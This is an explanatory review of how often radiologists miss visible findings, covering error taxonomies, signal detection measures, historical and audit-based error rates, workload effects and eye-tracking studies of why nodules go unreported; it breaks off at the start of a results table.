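# Missed findings and disagreement among expert radiologists

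## What does reading a scan involve, and what counts as a missed finding?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to find and follow disease. A radiologist is a doctor who interprets these images and writes a report for the clinician who requested them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an estimate of one billion imaging examinations a year worldwide, and radiologists interpret most of them.

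Some of those interpretations are wrong. A radiologist may overlook a tumour that is obvious to anyone who looks at the same image a year later, or may see it and mistake it for something harmless. These errors are common enough that radiologists and psychologists have studied them since the 1940s. One estimate that Brady quotes is that they occur in 3–5% of readings in day-to-day practice.

### From the request to the report

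A reading starts with a request from the referring clinician. For examinations that use ionising radiation, UK law requires the clinician to give an adequate history and state the clinical question. In its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the Royal College of Radiologists asks for the same with every other kind of scan. The history helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In a 1997 experiment that Brady describes, five experienced radiologists read a mix of normal and abnormal plain films twice, five months apart, first without clinical information and then with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

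The Royal College of Radiologists expects radiologists to review every image acquired, including the rough images that staff use to plan the scan and parts of the body that nobody asked about. An abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan is called an incidental finding, and the radiologist should report it if it matters to the patient.

The search depends on the type of image. A plain film flattens the body into a single picture, so the ribs, vessels and heart lie over the lungs. In a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, strands of tissue at different depths may cross and look like one star-shaped structure (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). A CT scanner instead produces a stack of thin cross-sections, which the reader scrolls through on a screen. The stack removes much of the overlap but gives the reader far more to examine. A cross-sectional examination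 can contain hundreds or even thousands of images, according to Waite, Farooq and colleagues (2020) in *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*. British figures in Brady's review show that the number of images per CT examination grew by 49% to 75%, depending on the body part, between 2007 and 2010.

The reader then compares the new images with any earlier ones. A small shadow in the lung that has stayed the same size for eight years is usually harmless, but the same shadow may be alarming if it was not there last spring.

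*All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide reviewed by committees of three American professional bodies for radiologists and radiologic technologists, includes a sample report. A 64-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer has new abdominal pain. The radiologist compares her CT scan with one from more than eight years before, goes through the organs one at a time and ends with an "impression": nothing on the scan explains the pain, some small spots in the kidneys are probably benign cysts, and the liver looks fatty. Nobody had asked about the kidneys or the liver. According to the guide, when a report doesn't mention a region, the radiologist has usually looked there and found no problem. This makes a missed finding hard to detect from the report, because an organ may be called "normal" or left out whether it is healthy or the radiologist overlooked a tumour in it.

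### How radiologists learn to see

Radiologists learn by apprenticeship. A resident, meaning a doctor in specialist training, reads thousands of cases over several years while senior colleagues correct the readings. Dutch residents take a national test twice a year, and Waite and colleagues use the results to track how the skill develops. Scores on questions about images rose by about 17 percentage points in the first year. The yearly gain then halved repeatedly, to about 2 points at the end of training. For the first three years, image scores also rose faster than scores on factual questions, which suggests that much of the early learning comes from seeing images rather than from textbooks.

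Much of what residents learn in this way is hard to write down. Waite and colleagues ask, "How do you teach to see a nodule?" Experts are poor at describing their own method, and the search pattern they recommend may differ from the one they use. Instructors have long told students to cover a chest film in a fixed order. In one comparison, students with this training inspected more of the image than untrained students but interpreted it no better. Experts themselves tend not to follow a fixed order on plain films; what they see on the film seems to guide where they look next.

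Practice without rules, on the other hand, can work quickly on a narrow task. In an experiment described in the same review, people with no knowledge of X-rays viewed 1,280 hip images with feedback in 52 minutes, and the best of them then detected hip fractures about as accurately as board-certified radiologists. This result covers only one kind of fracture and the top performers, and nobody knows how far it extends to other diseases. Still, it makes it plausible that a good part of the skill is tuned perception, which people can have without being able to put it into words.

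### Unseen, misjudged or open to dispute

Radiologists usually divide reading errors into two classes. In a perceptual error, the reader does not notice a visible finding. In an interpretive error, often called a cognitive error, the reader notices the finding but misjudges what it means. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and interpretive errors at 20–40%.

One of the larger collections behind such figures comes from Kim and Mansfield, who in 2014 classified 1,269 errors that a US Army medical centre had reviewed at its case conferences over eight years. According to Brady's summary, 42% were visible abnormalities that went unreported. In another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality but missed another, and in 7% the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series. These three kinds of missed finding made up 71% of the errors,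 while faulty reasoning about something the radiologist had seen made up 9%. Trusting a previous report too much accounted for 6%, and not consulting previous images for 5%. Somebody later discovered each of these errors and thought it worth a conference, so the mix in ordinary work may differ.

A more basic difficulty with the division is that whoever classifies an error usually has only the report to go on. If the report leaves out a tumour, they cannot tell whether the radiologist failed to notice it or noticed it and dismissed it. Waite and colleagues point out that, in practice, radiologists label every omission "perceptual". Eye-tracking studies show that this is often wrong, and lack of knowledge can also cause omissions. Their review reproduces a knee X-ray with a dent in the end of the thigh bone, a sign associated with a torn ligament. Several radiologists missed the dent although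 they had unlimited time and knew that the film was abnormal, probably because they did not know the sign.

In some cases it is unclear whether anyone made an error. Brady objects to using the word loosely because it implies that the correct answer is beyond dispute and that the radiologist should have reached it. A report is an opinion, which a doctor forms by weighing an image against the patient's history and the likelihood of various diseases. Suppose one radiologist takes a faint shadow at the base of the lung for an old scar and a second recommends another scan in three months. Both views may be reasonable at the time, whatever happens to the patient later. Brady calls such a difference a discrepancy, and keeps "error" for a reading that departs substantially from what the radiologist's peers would agree on.

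*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* defines the terms differently. It uses "discrepancy" for any disagreement between two readings, and "error" for a reading that conflicts with an appropriate reference standard (whatever counts as the truth about the case). Under either usage, a discrepancy rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, because some disagreements are defensible and two readers who agree may both be wrong.

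Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that the test for negligence is whether the radiologist used the skill and care of a reasonable radiologist. A radiologist can meet that test, follow every proper procedure and still fail to see an abnormality that is apparent in retrospect. Hindsight makes this hard to accept, because even jurors can see the abnormality once someone has pointed to it, and expert witnesses who know how the case ended tend to overrate how visible it was beforehand.

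Brady is a practising radiologist, and his profession has an interest in this conclusion. But his main evidence is hard to dismiss, because studies over more than sixty years report high discrepancy rates across all kinds of imaging, which a few incompetent doctors could hardly produce. A common type of miss may still result from carelessness in a given case, so this evidence cannot show that any particular reading was free of fault. Brady accepts that a threshold of acceptable practice exists and admits that it is hard to locate. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, also treat errors as inevitable in complex work. They let departments sort cases into errors, discrepancies, near misses and "good spots" for teaching, but forbid them to grade the severity of a mistake.

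### Counting hits and misses

To measure how well someone reads scans, a researcher needs a reference standard, such as a biopsy, the patient's later history or the consensus of an expert panel. But biopsies exist only for patients whose doctors had a reason to take tissue. Later history is often unavailable because, as Wolfe observes, a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and never come to the researcher's notice again. He also reports that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious.

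Given a reference standard, every case falls into one of four cells. The table shows 1,000 invented cases, 100 of them with disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports disease | 80 (hits) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Reader reports no disease | 20 (misses) | 810 (correct rejections) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases with the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal: 80 in 100, or 80%, which leaves a miss rate of 20%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal: 810 in 900, or 90%, which leaves a false positive rate of 10%. (Psychologists often use "sensitivity" for a different quantity, d′, which comes up below. Here the word always has its medical meaning.)

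The practical effect of these percentages depends on the prevalence of cancer. In the table, 80 of the 170 positive reports are correct, a little under half. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to figures in Wolfe. With four cancers per 1,000 women and the same sensitivity and specificity, the reader would catch about three, miss about one and raise some 100 false alarms. Someone who called every mammogram normal without looking would be right 996 times out of 1,000, so the overall percentage of correct answers barely measures skill at finding cancer.

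### Skill and threshold

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how well the reader can tell diseased cases from healthy ones and on how willing the reader is to report disease. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions about ambiguous evidence, separates these two factors.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Both healthy and diseased cases vary in how suspicious they look. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, but the curve for diseased cases is centered at a higher value. The two curves overlap because a harmless scar can look worse than a small cancer. The reader sets a threshold, or criterion, and reports disease whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, which applies the theory to family doctors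 who suspect cancer, explains that a higher criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, while a lower one increases both. As long as the curves overlap, no criterion can eliminate both misses and false alarms.

Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

The hit rate is the same as sensitivity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the healthy curve is centred at 0, the diseased curve at d′ and the threshold is at t, then the share of healthy cases beyond the threshold has a z of −t, and the share of diseased cases has a z of d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second, as the formula does, removes t and leaves d′, whatever threshold the reader chose.

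The position of the threshold has its own measure:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

With the same substitutions, c equals t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c marks a conservative reader, who leans towards "no disease", and a negative c marks a liberal one (*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, an experiment with images of blood cells). A reader with a d′ of zero is guessing. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports an average d′ of 0.74 for radiologists detecting a lung nodule in an image shown for a fifth of a second, and 0.26 for people without training.

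The reader in the table has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1, and a c of 0.22. Two colleagues with the same d′ could read the same 1,000 cases and get different results. A liberal reader (c = −0.22) would find 90 of the 100 diseased cases and raise 180 false alarms. A strict reader (c = 0.99) would raise only 18 false alarms but find only 53 of the diseased cases. The strict reader would miss 47 patients, compared with 10 for the liberal reader, although both are equally good at telling disease from health. The strict reader would also classify more of the 1,000 cases correctly, 935 compared with 810.

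The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. All three readers sit on the same curve at different points. The area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy independently of the threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination and about 0.93 for these three readers. Choosing the best point on the curve requires a judgment about how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, which visual skill cannot settle.

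Radiologists differ in both skill and preferences. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found that the rate at which radiologists diagnosed pneumonia varied widely. They attribute a large part of this variation to skill, and criticise the usual assumption that it reflects preferences alone.

This simple form of the theory treats a case as a single decision, but a reader can find one abnormality in an image, miss a second and mark a healthy spot as a third. It also does not distinguish a nodule that the reader never looked at from one too faint to make out, because both contribute equally little evidence and lower d′ in the same way.

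A visible finding may thus go unreported because its signal is weak, so that it looks much like the healthy tissue around it. A conspicuous finding may also be missed because the reader's search never reached it or because the reader was attending to something else. Or the reader may notice a finding but judge the evidence too weak to report. Clearer images would help with the first kind of failure, a better search with the second, and a lower threshold for reporting with the third, but each remedy would do little for the other two. The central question about missed findings is therefore which of them come from which cause.

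## How often do radiologists miss findings that are visible in retrospect?

Papers on radiologists' errors often say that radiologists miss about 30% of abnormal films and make an error in 3–5% of the examinations they read on an ordinary working day. Reviews usually trace the first figure to L. Henry Garland, a San Francisco radiologist who published on reading errors between 1949 and 1959, but they disagree about what he counted and when.

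### The tuberculosis films

The research began in the 1940s, when health services were using cheap miniature X-rays to screen large populations for tuberculosis and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of film worked best. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, describes how this comparison of films became a study of the people reading them.

*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes how staff X-rayed everyone in one Veterans Administration institution, about 1,200 people, on four kinds of film, from a 35-millimetre miniature to the full-size celluloid film that hospitals used. Five radiologists and chest specialists, who had met beforehand to agree on their terms, read each set independently. Two to three months after finishing, they read the full-size films again.

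The readers differed so much that no type of film proved better than the others. From the same 1,256 full-size films, one reader picked out 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. On the 35-millimetre films, one expert, "reader N", overlooked 27% of the people he had called positive on the full-size films. But his first reading of the full-size films also left out 22% of the people he called positive on the second, so most of the small film's apparent weakness was due to his own inconsistency.

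Nobody in the study knew who really had tuberculosis. Comparing the films required knowing who was positive, but the films were the only way to find out, which Yerushalmy called "in a sense, a vicious circle". One way he dealt with this was to count a person as positive if at least three of the five readers called them positive on the full-size film, which gave 61 people. This vote reduces the effect of individual lapses, but a faint sign that only one reader noticed counts as a false alarm even if the patient was ill.

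Garland followed up this work in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949) and looked back on a decade of it in *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959). Later writers date the discovery to one of these two papers, although the report on the veterans' films is older than both. *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, gives 1949. *Bias in Radiology* (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, 2018) and *In the Literature* (Shore, 2007) give 1959.

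Accounts of the number also differ. In the RSNA account, experienced radiologists missed important findings in about 30% of the chest films that showed disease. Lysen describes the 30% as the share of cases in which readers disagreed with one another, and adds that they disagreed with themselves in about 20%. Busby and colleagues report a 32% error rate on abnormal films, made up of 30% misses and 2% false positives.

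An example from Garland (1959) shows how the same mistakes can give different error rates. In a series of 100 films, 10 show disease. A reader misses three of the ten and wrongly reports disease in two of the other 90. That is five mistakes in 100 films, or 5%. But the purpose of the survey is to find the ten patients with disease, so the more useful figure is the 30% of them that the reader missed. Garland then added the 2% of normal films wrongly reported as diseased and arrived at about 32%. That sum is not an error rate for abnormal films or any other group, because the two percentages are shares of different groups.

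Garland's figure is also given as a 30% disagreement rate, which is probably the same measurement as the miss rate. If one reader calls 50 of 1,256 films positive and another calls 100, they can disagree on at most 150 films, or 12%. A 30% disagreement rate on films like these makes sense only as a share of the films that at least one reader called positive. When a vote among readers decides which films are positive, missing a positive film amounts to disagreeing with one's colleagues. Garland's figure is therefore a better measure of how consistently experts pick out subtle shadows than of how many tuberculosis patients they missed.

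### Why 30% and 3–5% can both be right

Both famous numbers appear in the example of 100 films. The share of all examinations that contain a miss is the prevalence of abnormal examinations multiplied by the miss rate:

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

If one study in ten is abnormal, a radiologist who misses 30% of abnormal studies misses a finding in 3% of all studies. Two false positives per 100 studies bring the total error rate to 5%.

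The everyday error rate comes instead from audits, in which reviewers check colleagues' finished work and count the readings they consider wrong. A University of Texas group that did this in six community hospitals found errors in 4.4% of interpretations. A trial of RADPEER, an American peer-review scheme, covered more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists and found a rate of 3–3.5%. In a third audit, of 6,703 cases read by 26 radiologists, the rate was 3.48%. Brady applies a 4% rate to the world's billion examinations a year and gets about 40 million errors.

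The two numbers agree only if we assume that about one study in ten is abnormal. The share may be much higher among CT scans of hospital patients. If it were 40%, a 30% miss rate would mean a miss in 12% of all scans, about three times what these audits found. Part of that gap probably reflects a lower miss rate in hospital patients, because much of their disease is large and expected. Garland's 30% came from a search for small signs in people who mostly felt well.

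The rest of the gap may come from the audits themselves. If the reviewer misses the same nodule as the first radiologist, the audit records the reading as correct. An audit may also count a defensible disagreement as an error, which raises the measured error rate. The 3–5% is therefore best understood as the share of readings a colleague would object to. The share with a missed finding may be much higher, though many of those findings would make no difference to the patient.

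The largest audit here comes from a children's hospital in Boston. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) draws on more than 477,000 cases that Taylor's department had reviewed since 2003. Reviewers compared each report with a second look at the images and with what later happened to the patient, and they found 11,346 discrepancies, or 2.4%. Checking outcomes made the audit stricter than a second opinion alone, because outcomes can expose an error that both radiologists made. But not every child has a later operation or scan that shows whether the report was right, and the 2.4% includes misinterpretations as well as misses.

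Taylor reports that 48–80% of errors are perceptual, citing an earlier paper from his department and a 2012 collection by Donald and Barnard. That collection held 558 errors from meetings where radiologists discuss mistakes that have been discovered, known as discrepancy meetings, and 80% of them were perceptual. Like the army medical centre's conference cases, the collection doesn't include the total number of examinations read, so it can't be used to calculate how often radiologists make such mistakes.

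Error rates also differ widely between types of examination, which a department-wide average doesn't show. Brady cites a 2001 estimate that the rate of clinically significant errors ranges from 2% to 20%, depending on the examination.

### Looking back from a known cancer

A different way to count misses starts with patients whose disease came to light later. Researchers collect proven cancers, retrieve earlier images that a radiologist had reported as normal, and ask reviewers whether the cancer is visible on them. The share in which it is visible is the retrospective miss rate. Four studies of missed cancers listed by Brady show how far such results can differ:

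| Cancers the researchers started from | Result |
|---|---|
| Lung cancers, with the patients' previous chest films (1981) | 40% false negatives: lesions visible earlier but not reported |
| Lung cancers found through X-ray screening (1983) | 90% visible on earlier films, in one case 53 months before |
| Breast cancers too small to feel, with the previous mammograms (1993) | 41% visible to reviewers who did not know the outcome, 75% to reviewers who did |
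| Lung cancers diagnosed on plain chest films (1999) | 19% missed |

The mammography study is the most informative because it measured the effect of hindsight directly. Knowing the outcome raised the share of cancers rated "visible" on the old mammograms from 41% to 75%, so nearly half of the cancers that informed reviewers could see did not stand out to reviewers without that knowledge. A reviewer with the later mammogram knows which part of which breast to examine, and can match a faint density on the old image to the tumour that grew there. The radiologist who first read the old mammogram saw that density as one of many in a breast that was probably healthy.

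Busby and colleagues describe hindsight bias as playing down, in retrospect, how hard the original diagnosis was. A more basic reason for the 75% is that the informed reviewer also has an easier task, because they don't have to search and already know the patient has cancer. Even a perfectly fair-minded reviewer could therefore see more than the first radiologist had any reasonable chance of seeing.

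The 41% is also hard to interpret because reviewers in a study usually expect more cancers than they would in a screening clinic, which may make them readier to report a doubtful shadow. Without their false positive rate, we cannot tell whether they were better at spotting cancers than the first radiologist or used a lower threshold for reporting them.

Retrospective miss rates also leave out the cancers that radiologists caught the first time, so they don't measure the share of all visible cancers that radiologists miss. Suppose 100 women have a visible cancer at their first screening, and radiologists catch 80 and miss 20. By the second screening, another 30 women have developed new cancers. The clinic now finds 50 cancers, and reviewers can see 20 of them on the first mammograms. The retrospective miss rate is 20 in 50, or 40%, although radiologists missed only 20% of the cancers visible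 at the first screening.

In the 1999 lung cancer study, *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, Longo reports that three radiologists judged by consensus that 49 of 259 proven cancers had gone unreported on an earlier film. The 259 include cancers that radiologists reported promptly, so this proportion is closer to the chance that a radiologist overlooks a visible cancer, which is what a patient would want to know. The median missed tumour was 16 millimetres across, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. However, the three radiologists judged the films in retrospect, so some of the 49 may have been harder to see at the time than they seemed later.

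The 90% from lung screening is at the other extreme. When a patient has a series of films, a reviewer can start with the obvious tumour and trace it back through the earlier films until it is no longer visible. Probably few radiologists would have acted on the earliest of those shadows, especially one seen more than four years before diagnosis. The result is therefore a poor estimate of error, though it is useful evidence of how slowly some tumours grow.

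### Has the error rate stayed the same for 75 years?

Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State University, is a prominent advocate of the view that the error rate has not changed since 1949. "We have a field that a radiologist of 1949 would not recognize," he told RSNA, "and yet the error rate is the same." He attributes this to a human factor that better technology and knowledge do not change. In Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years*, he says that good, well-trained, well-rested radiologists will still have an error rate of 3–4%. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes*, a review by Bruno, Walker and Abujudeh (2015), is more cautious. It says only that the overall rate does not appear to have changed, and dates the first estimate to the 1960s.

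In 1976, researchers at the University of Missouri reported a 30% error rate among staff radiologists reading chest films, bone films and gut examinations. In studies from the 1990s, the average reader of barium enemas, X-rays of the bowel filled with a contrast liquid, missed 30% of visible lesions. The studies that Brady lists run from 1949 to 2008 and show no obvious decline in error rates, which suggests that better equipment has not eliminated most reading errors.

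But similar miss rates from different tests are weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same. The readers in the veterans' study looked for tuberculosis on chest films, and a vote determined the correct answer. The barium studies looked at growths in the bowel and checked the readings against colonoscopy, which also misses some growths. Showing that the rate hasn't changed would require similar cases of similar difficulty, judged by the same standard at both dates. None of the studies cited for the claim provides this.

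The choice of cases alone could produce much of the agreement. Researchers who want to compare readers need films that some people get right and others get wrong, so they tend to choose cases of middling difficulty, which makes a miss rate of around 30% unsurprising. The early results also came from difficult films. Francis Weber, then head of the US tuberculosis control division, stressed in the same journal issue as Yerushalmy's paper that the lesions were small and subtle.

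Better equipment also changes what counts as a miss. A five-millimetre nodule that did not show on a 1949 film did not count as a miss, but a modern CT scan shows it, so overlooking it is now an error. Suppose scanners reveal 100 tumours where older equipment revealed ten, and radiologists find 70 where they once found seven. The miss rate is still 30%, even though patients may be much better off. A flat miss rate therefore cannot show that technology has failed to help. Bruno might well accept this, since his point is about readers.

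The starting point for the everyday rate is also uncertain. Busby and colleagues credit Garland with a daily rate of 3–4%, but he explained the denominators using an imaginary set of 100 films, and its total was 5%. The 3–4% is closer to the results of the later audits. If nobody audited ordinary practice in Garland's day, there is no measured everyday rate from 1949 to compare with today's.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Bruno's, that radiologists still miss a substantial share of subtle findings despite decades of better images. It is unknown whether that share has risen, fallen or stayed the same, because published rates vary so widely between tasks that even a halving could go unnoticed.

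### Workload, speed and fatigue

If the rate has been flat, one possible reason is a fixed limit in human perception. Another is that better images made each finding easier to see while heavier workloads left radiologists less time to look for it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Workloads have grown. In Taylor's department, a single CT or MRI examination often contains more than 3,000 images, so viewing each for one second would take at least 50 minutes. Staffing hasn't always kept up. Brady cites a survey showing that in 2009 Ireland had about two-thirds of the consultant radiologists it needed by international norms. Bettina Siewert, a radiologist in Boston, told RSNA that short-staffing during the COVID-19 pandemic forced people to work faster, which made it easy to miss things. She also said that radiologists who are interrupted in the middle of a CT may forget where they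 stopped and never examine the rest.

Some evidence suggests that heavy workloads cause errors. Brady reports that error rates for body CT scans rise substantially once a radiologist reads more than 20 in a day, although the busiest days may also bring sicker patients and more interruptions. In a more controlled comparison, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues tested radiologists on 60 bone examinations at the beginning and end of a workday. By the end of the day, their eyes focused less well and they detected fewer fractures, and residents declined more than senior doctors. In some older experiments, readers found fewer lung nodules late in the day, but in others the time of day made no difference.

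One reason to doubt that workload explains most misses is that the problem is older than the modern workload. Readers in the 1940s disagreed about single chest films, decades before anyone had to scroll through a CT scan. Those readers may still have been tired, because they had more than a thousand survey films to read, and Lysen notes that researchers at the time were already discussing how often readers needed to rest their eyes. Garland's colleagues also made a workload argument, and used to tell him that they would do better in their everyday work than his busy investigators did.

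The second reason is that, according to Brady, changes to radiologists' working conditions, such as shorter hours, less pressure to keep up the pace and fewer interruptions, have had a negligible effect on errors in studies. If fatigue and haste caused most misses, these changes should have helped noticeably. The changes may have been too small, or the studies may have been unable to detect a modest benefit because errors affect only a few per cent of readings. Still, these studies are the most direct test of the workload account that Brady mentions, and their results count against it.

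Fatigue and speed probably add errors to a base rate that rested radiologists would have anyway. Krupinski's experiment supports the idea that fatigue adds errors, since the same doctors did worse at the end of the day, and the inconsistency of readers like N supports the idea of a base rate. The size of each effect will vary with the task. A department whose radiologists read 40 CT scans a day may benefit a good deal from hiring more of them, while one with a light workload would have to look for other causes of its misses.

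## Do radiologists look at the findings they miss?

A report that leaves out a nodule does not show whether the radiologist looked at it. Researchers find this out with an eye tracker, a camera-based device that records where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

This works because people see sharply only in a small area around the point they are looking at. The fovea, the part of the retina with the highest resolution, covers the central 2 to 4 degrees of the visual field, or one to two thumb-widths at arm's length. To examine a whole chest film, the eye has to jump from place to place, pausing briefly at each one. Each pause is called a fixation, and the total time the gaze spends on a spot is its dwell time.

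### Search, recognition and decision errors

Kundel, Nodine and colleagues developed the standard way of sorting misses in a series of studies that began in 1978. In a search error, the reader never fixated the finding. In a recognition error, the reader fixated it, but too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, the reader looked for long enough to recognise it but did not report it. Most researchers separate recognition errors from decision errors with a dwell-time cut-off of about one second, though Waite and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 1 second.

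In the 1978 study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the lung nodules they missed. The other 30% or so were search errors. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules and put decision errors at 30–45%. Waite and colleagues put them at about 40% for chest films, bone films and mammograms alike. On flat images, the three kinds of error therefore seem roughly equally common, and readers looked at most of the findings they missed. However, these proportions come from few people, as about a third of the 25 studies had three readers or fewer.

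Search errors are even rarer in some experiments. Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), asked seven experienced radiologists to find nodules 5 to 20 millimetres across on 120 chest images. The radiologists missed 27% of the 81 nodules. Four of them also read a subset of the images, containing 33 nodules, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they reported. In 65% of the misses they looked at the nodule for more than one second, which makes those misses decision errors by the usual definition.

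Manning and colleagues also calculated how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, its contrast, the sharpness of its edge and the clutter around it. The missed nodules were no less conspicuous than the ones radiologists found. This suggests that faintness was not the main problem, although the nodules varied little in size and contrast, which made a difference harder to detect. Manning and colleagues concluded that readers had trouble telling a nodule from normal anatomy. A sharper image might not help, because it would also sharpen the surrounding anatomy.

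Search errors probably matter more in CT, where nobody can look directly at every part of several hundred images. In an experiment described in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, 13 radiologists searched 40 lung scans for artificial nodules 5 millimetres across. On average, their gaze came within about three centimetres of only 27% of the lung. According to Van De Luecht and Reed, a nodule farther from the gaze than that had less than a 1% chance of being detected. But the radiologists also missed many nodules inside the area they had searched.

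How a radiologist moves through a stack of CT slices may affect how much they overlook. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one part of the lung while they scroll through the slices, and "scanners" search each slice widely before moving to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed put search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. Drillers also read about 45 chest CTs a week, compared with 20 for scanners, so experience may explain part of the gap.

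### Is one second the right cut-off?

Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, object to a single cut-off because different abnormalities need different dwell times. A reader may recognise a large mass almost at once but need several seconds to tell a small nodule from a blood vessel. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum reports that readers in one experiment gazed at missed abnormalities for more than seven seconds on average, and at detected ones for about nine and a half. With times like these, a one-second rule would class nearly all the misses as decision errors.

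Gaze also shows only where the eye pointed. On a flat film, a reader whose gaze rests on a nodule for three seconds may have been examining the rib that lies across it. Waite and colleagues' definition of a decision error allows for this, since it includes cases in which the reader never consciously recognised the abnormality. The name is misleading, because some "decision errors" may involve no decision about the abnormality.

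One way around the problem is to ask readers what they are thinking. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers read 58 chest films while saying aloud what they were focusing on. If an observer mentioned an abnormality and then dismissed it, the researchers had direct evidence of a decision. Adamo and colleagues report that this method classified a smaller share of errors as decision errors, and a larger share as recognition errors, than the dwell-time rule did. Readers had apparently looked at some abnormalities for more than a second without considering them.

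Talking aloud has its own drawback because it changed how well people searched. The observers showed less satisfaction of search than usual, and *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) suggests that each may have made up an informal checklist to have something to say. Readers may also consider a shadow so briefly that they never mention it. Verbal reports therefore probably undercount decisions, while the one-second rule probably overcounts them, so the true share of decision errors lies between the two.

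Recent work suggests that dwell time doesn't fully capture how the eye takes in detail. In a preprint, *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 26 people as they searched 148 chest films. They counted microsaccades, the tiny, largely involuntary movements the eye makes while it rests on a spot. When people found a nodule, they made more microsaccades while looking at it than while looking elsewhere, even in fixations of equal length, but this difference disappeared when they missed the nodule. Alexander and colleagues infer that microsaccades help people detect nodules, but the eye could also make more of these movements because the reader has begun to recognise something.

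### What experts take in at a glance

Expert radiologists reach an abnormality sooner than novices and with fewer fixations. Novices looking for a lung nodule spend more time on conspicuous but irrelevant structures, such as the heart. The usual explanation is that experts form an impression of the whole image before they examine any part of it.

Waite and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. In the older one, the global-focal model, the expert compares the first glimpse with a mental pattern of how normal and abnormal images look. Anything that departs from the normal pattern attracts the expert's gaze and is examined with sharp central vision. If still unsure, the expert can form a new overall impression and search again. In the other version, the glimpse has a smaller role. The expert picks up general properties of the image, such as the average size and orientation of its structures,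 and can tell from them that something is probably wrong but not where.

Researchers measure what people can learn from a glimpse by showing an image for about as long as a single fixation lasts. In the fifth-of-a-second test from *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists had a d′ of 0.74 and untrained people 0.26. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), radiologists would catch 64% of the nodules and raise a false alarm on 36% of the healthy images. Untrained people would catch 55% and raise a false alarm on 45%, barely better than guessing. Radiologists evidently learn something from a glance, but they would miss about a third of the nodules if they relied on it alone.

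It is less clear whether the glance improves the search that follows. Waite and colleagues mention experiments in which people saw a brief preview of an image and then searched it through a small moving window. The results did not support the idea that the preview helps. Most of the evidence for whole-image impressions comes from chest films and mammograms. A CT reader never sees the whole lung at once, so they can't form an impression of it from a first glimpse.

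When Alexander and colleagues grouped their participants by accuracy instead of job title, the most accurate were faster than the least accurate on obvious nodules but slower on extremely subtle ones. The most accurate also looked at more of the image on difficult films. The least accurate tended to guess after about eight seconds, however hard the film was. All the participants knew that each film contained a nodule, so the better readers had a reason to keep searching that they would lack in a clinic, where most films may be normal.

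### Nodules that radiologists may register without knowing it

If experts can pick up signs of disease before they locate it, their visual systems might also respond to nodules they never report. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* with six radiologists, who averaged 9.3 years of experience, and six people without medical training. All twelve searched 18 chest CTs. A panel of four radiologists had agreed that nine of the scans contained a total of 16 nodules and that the other nine contained none.

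The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules, or nine to ten each. DiGirolamo and colleagues measured how long each person's gaze stayed on the missed nodules and how large their pupils were, since pupils widen with arousal. They compared these measurements with those for the same places on the normal scans.

| | At missed nodules | Same places on normal scans | p |
|---|---|---|---|
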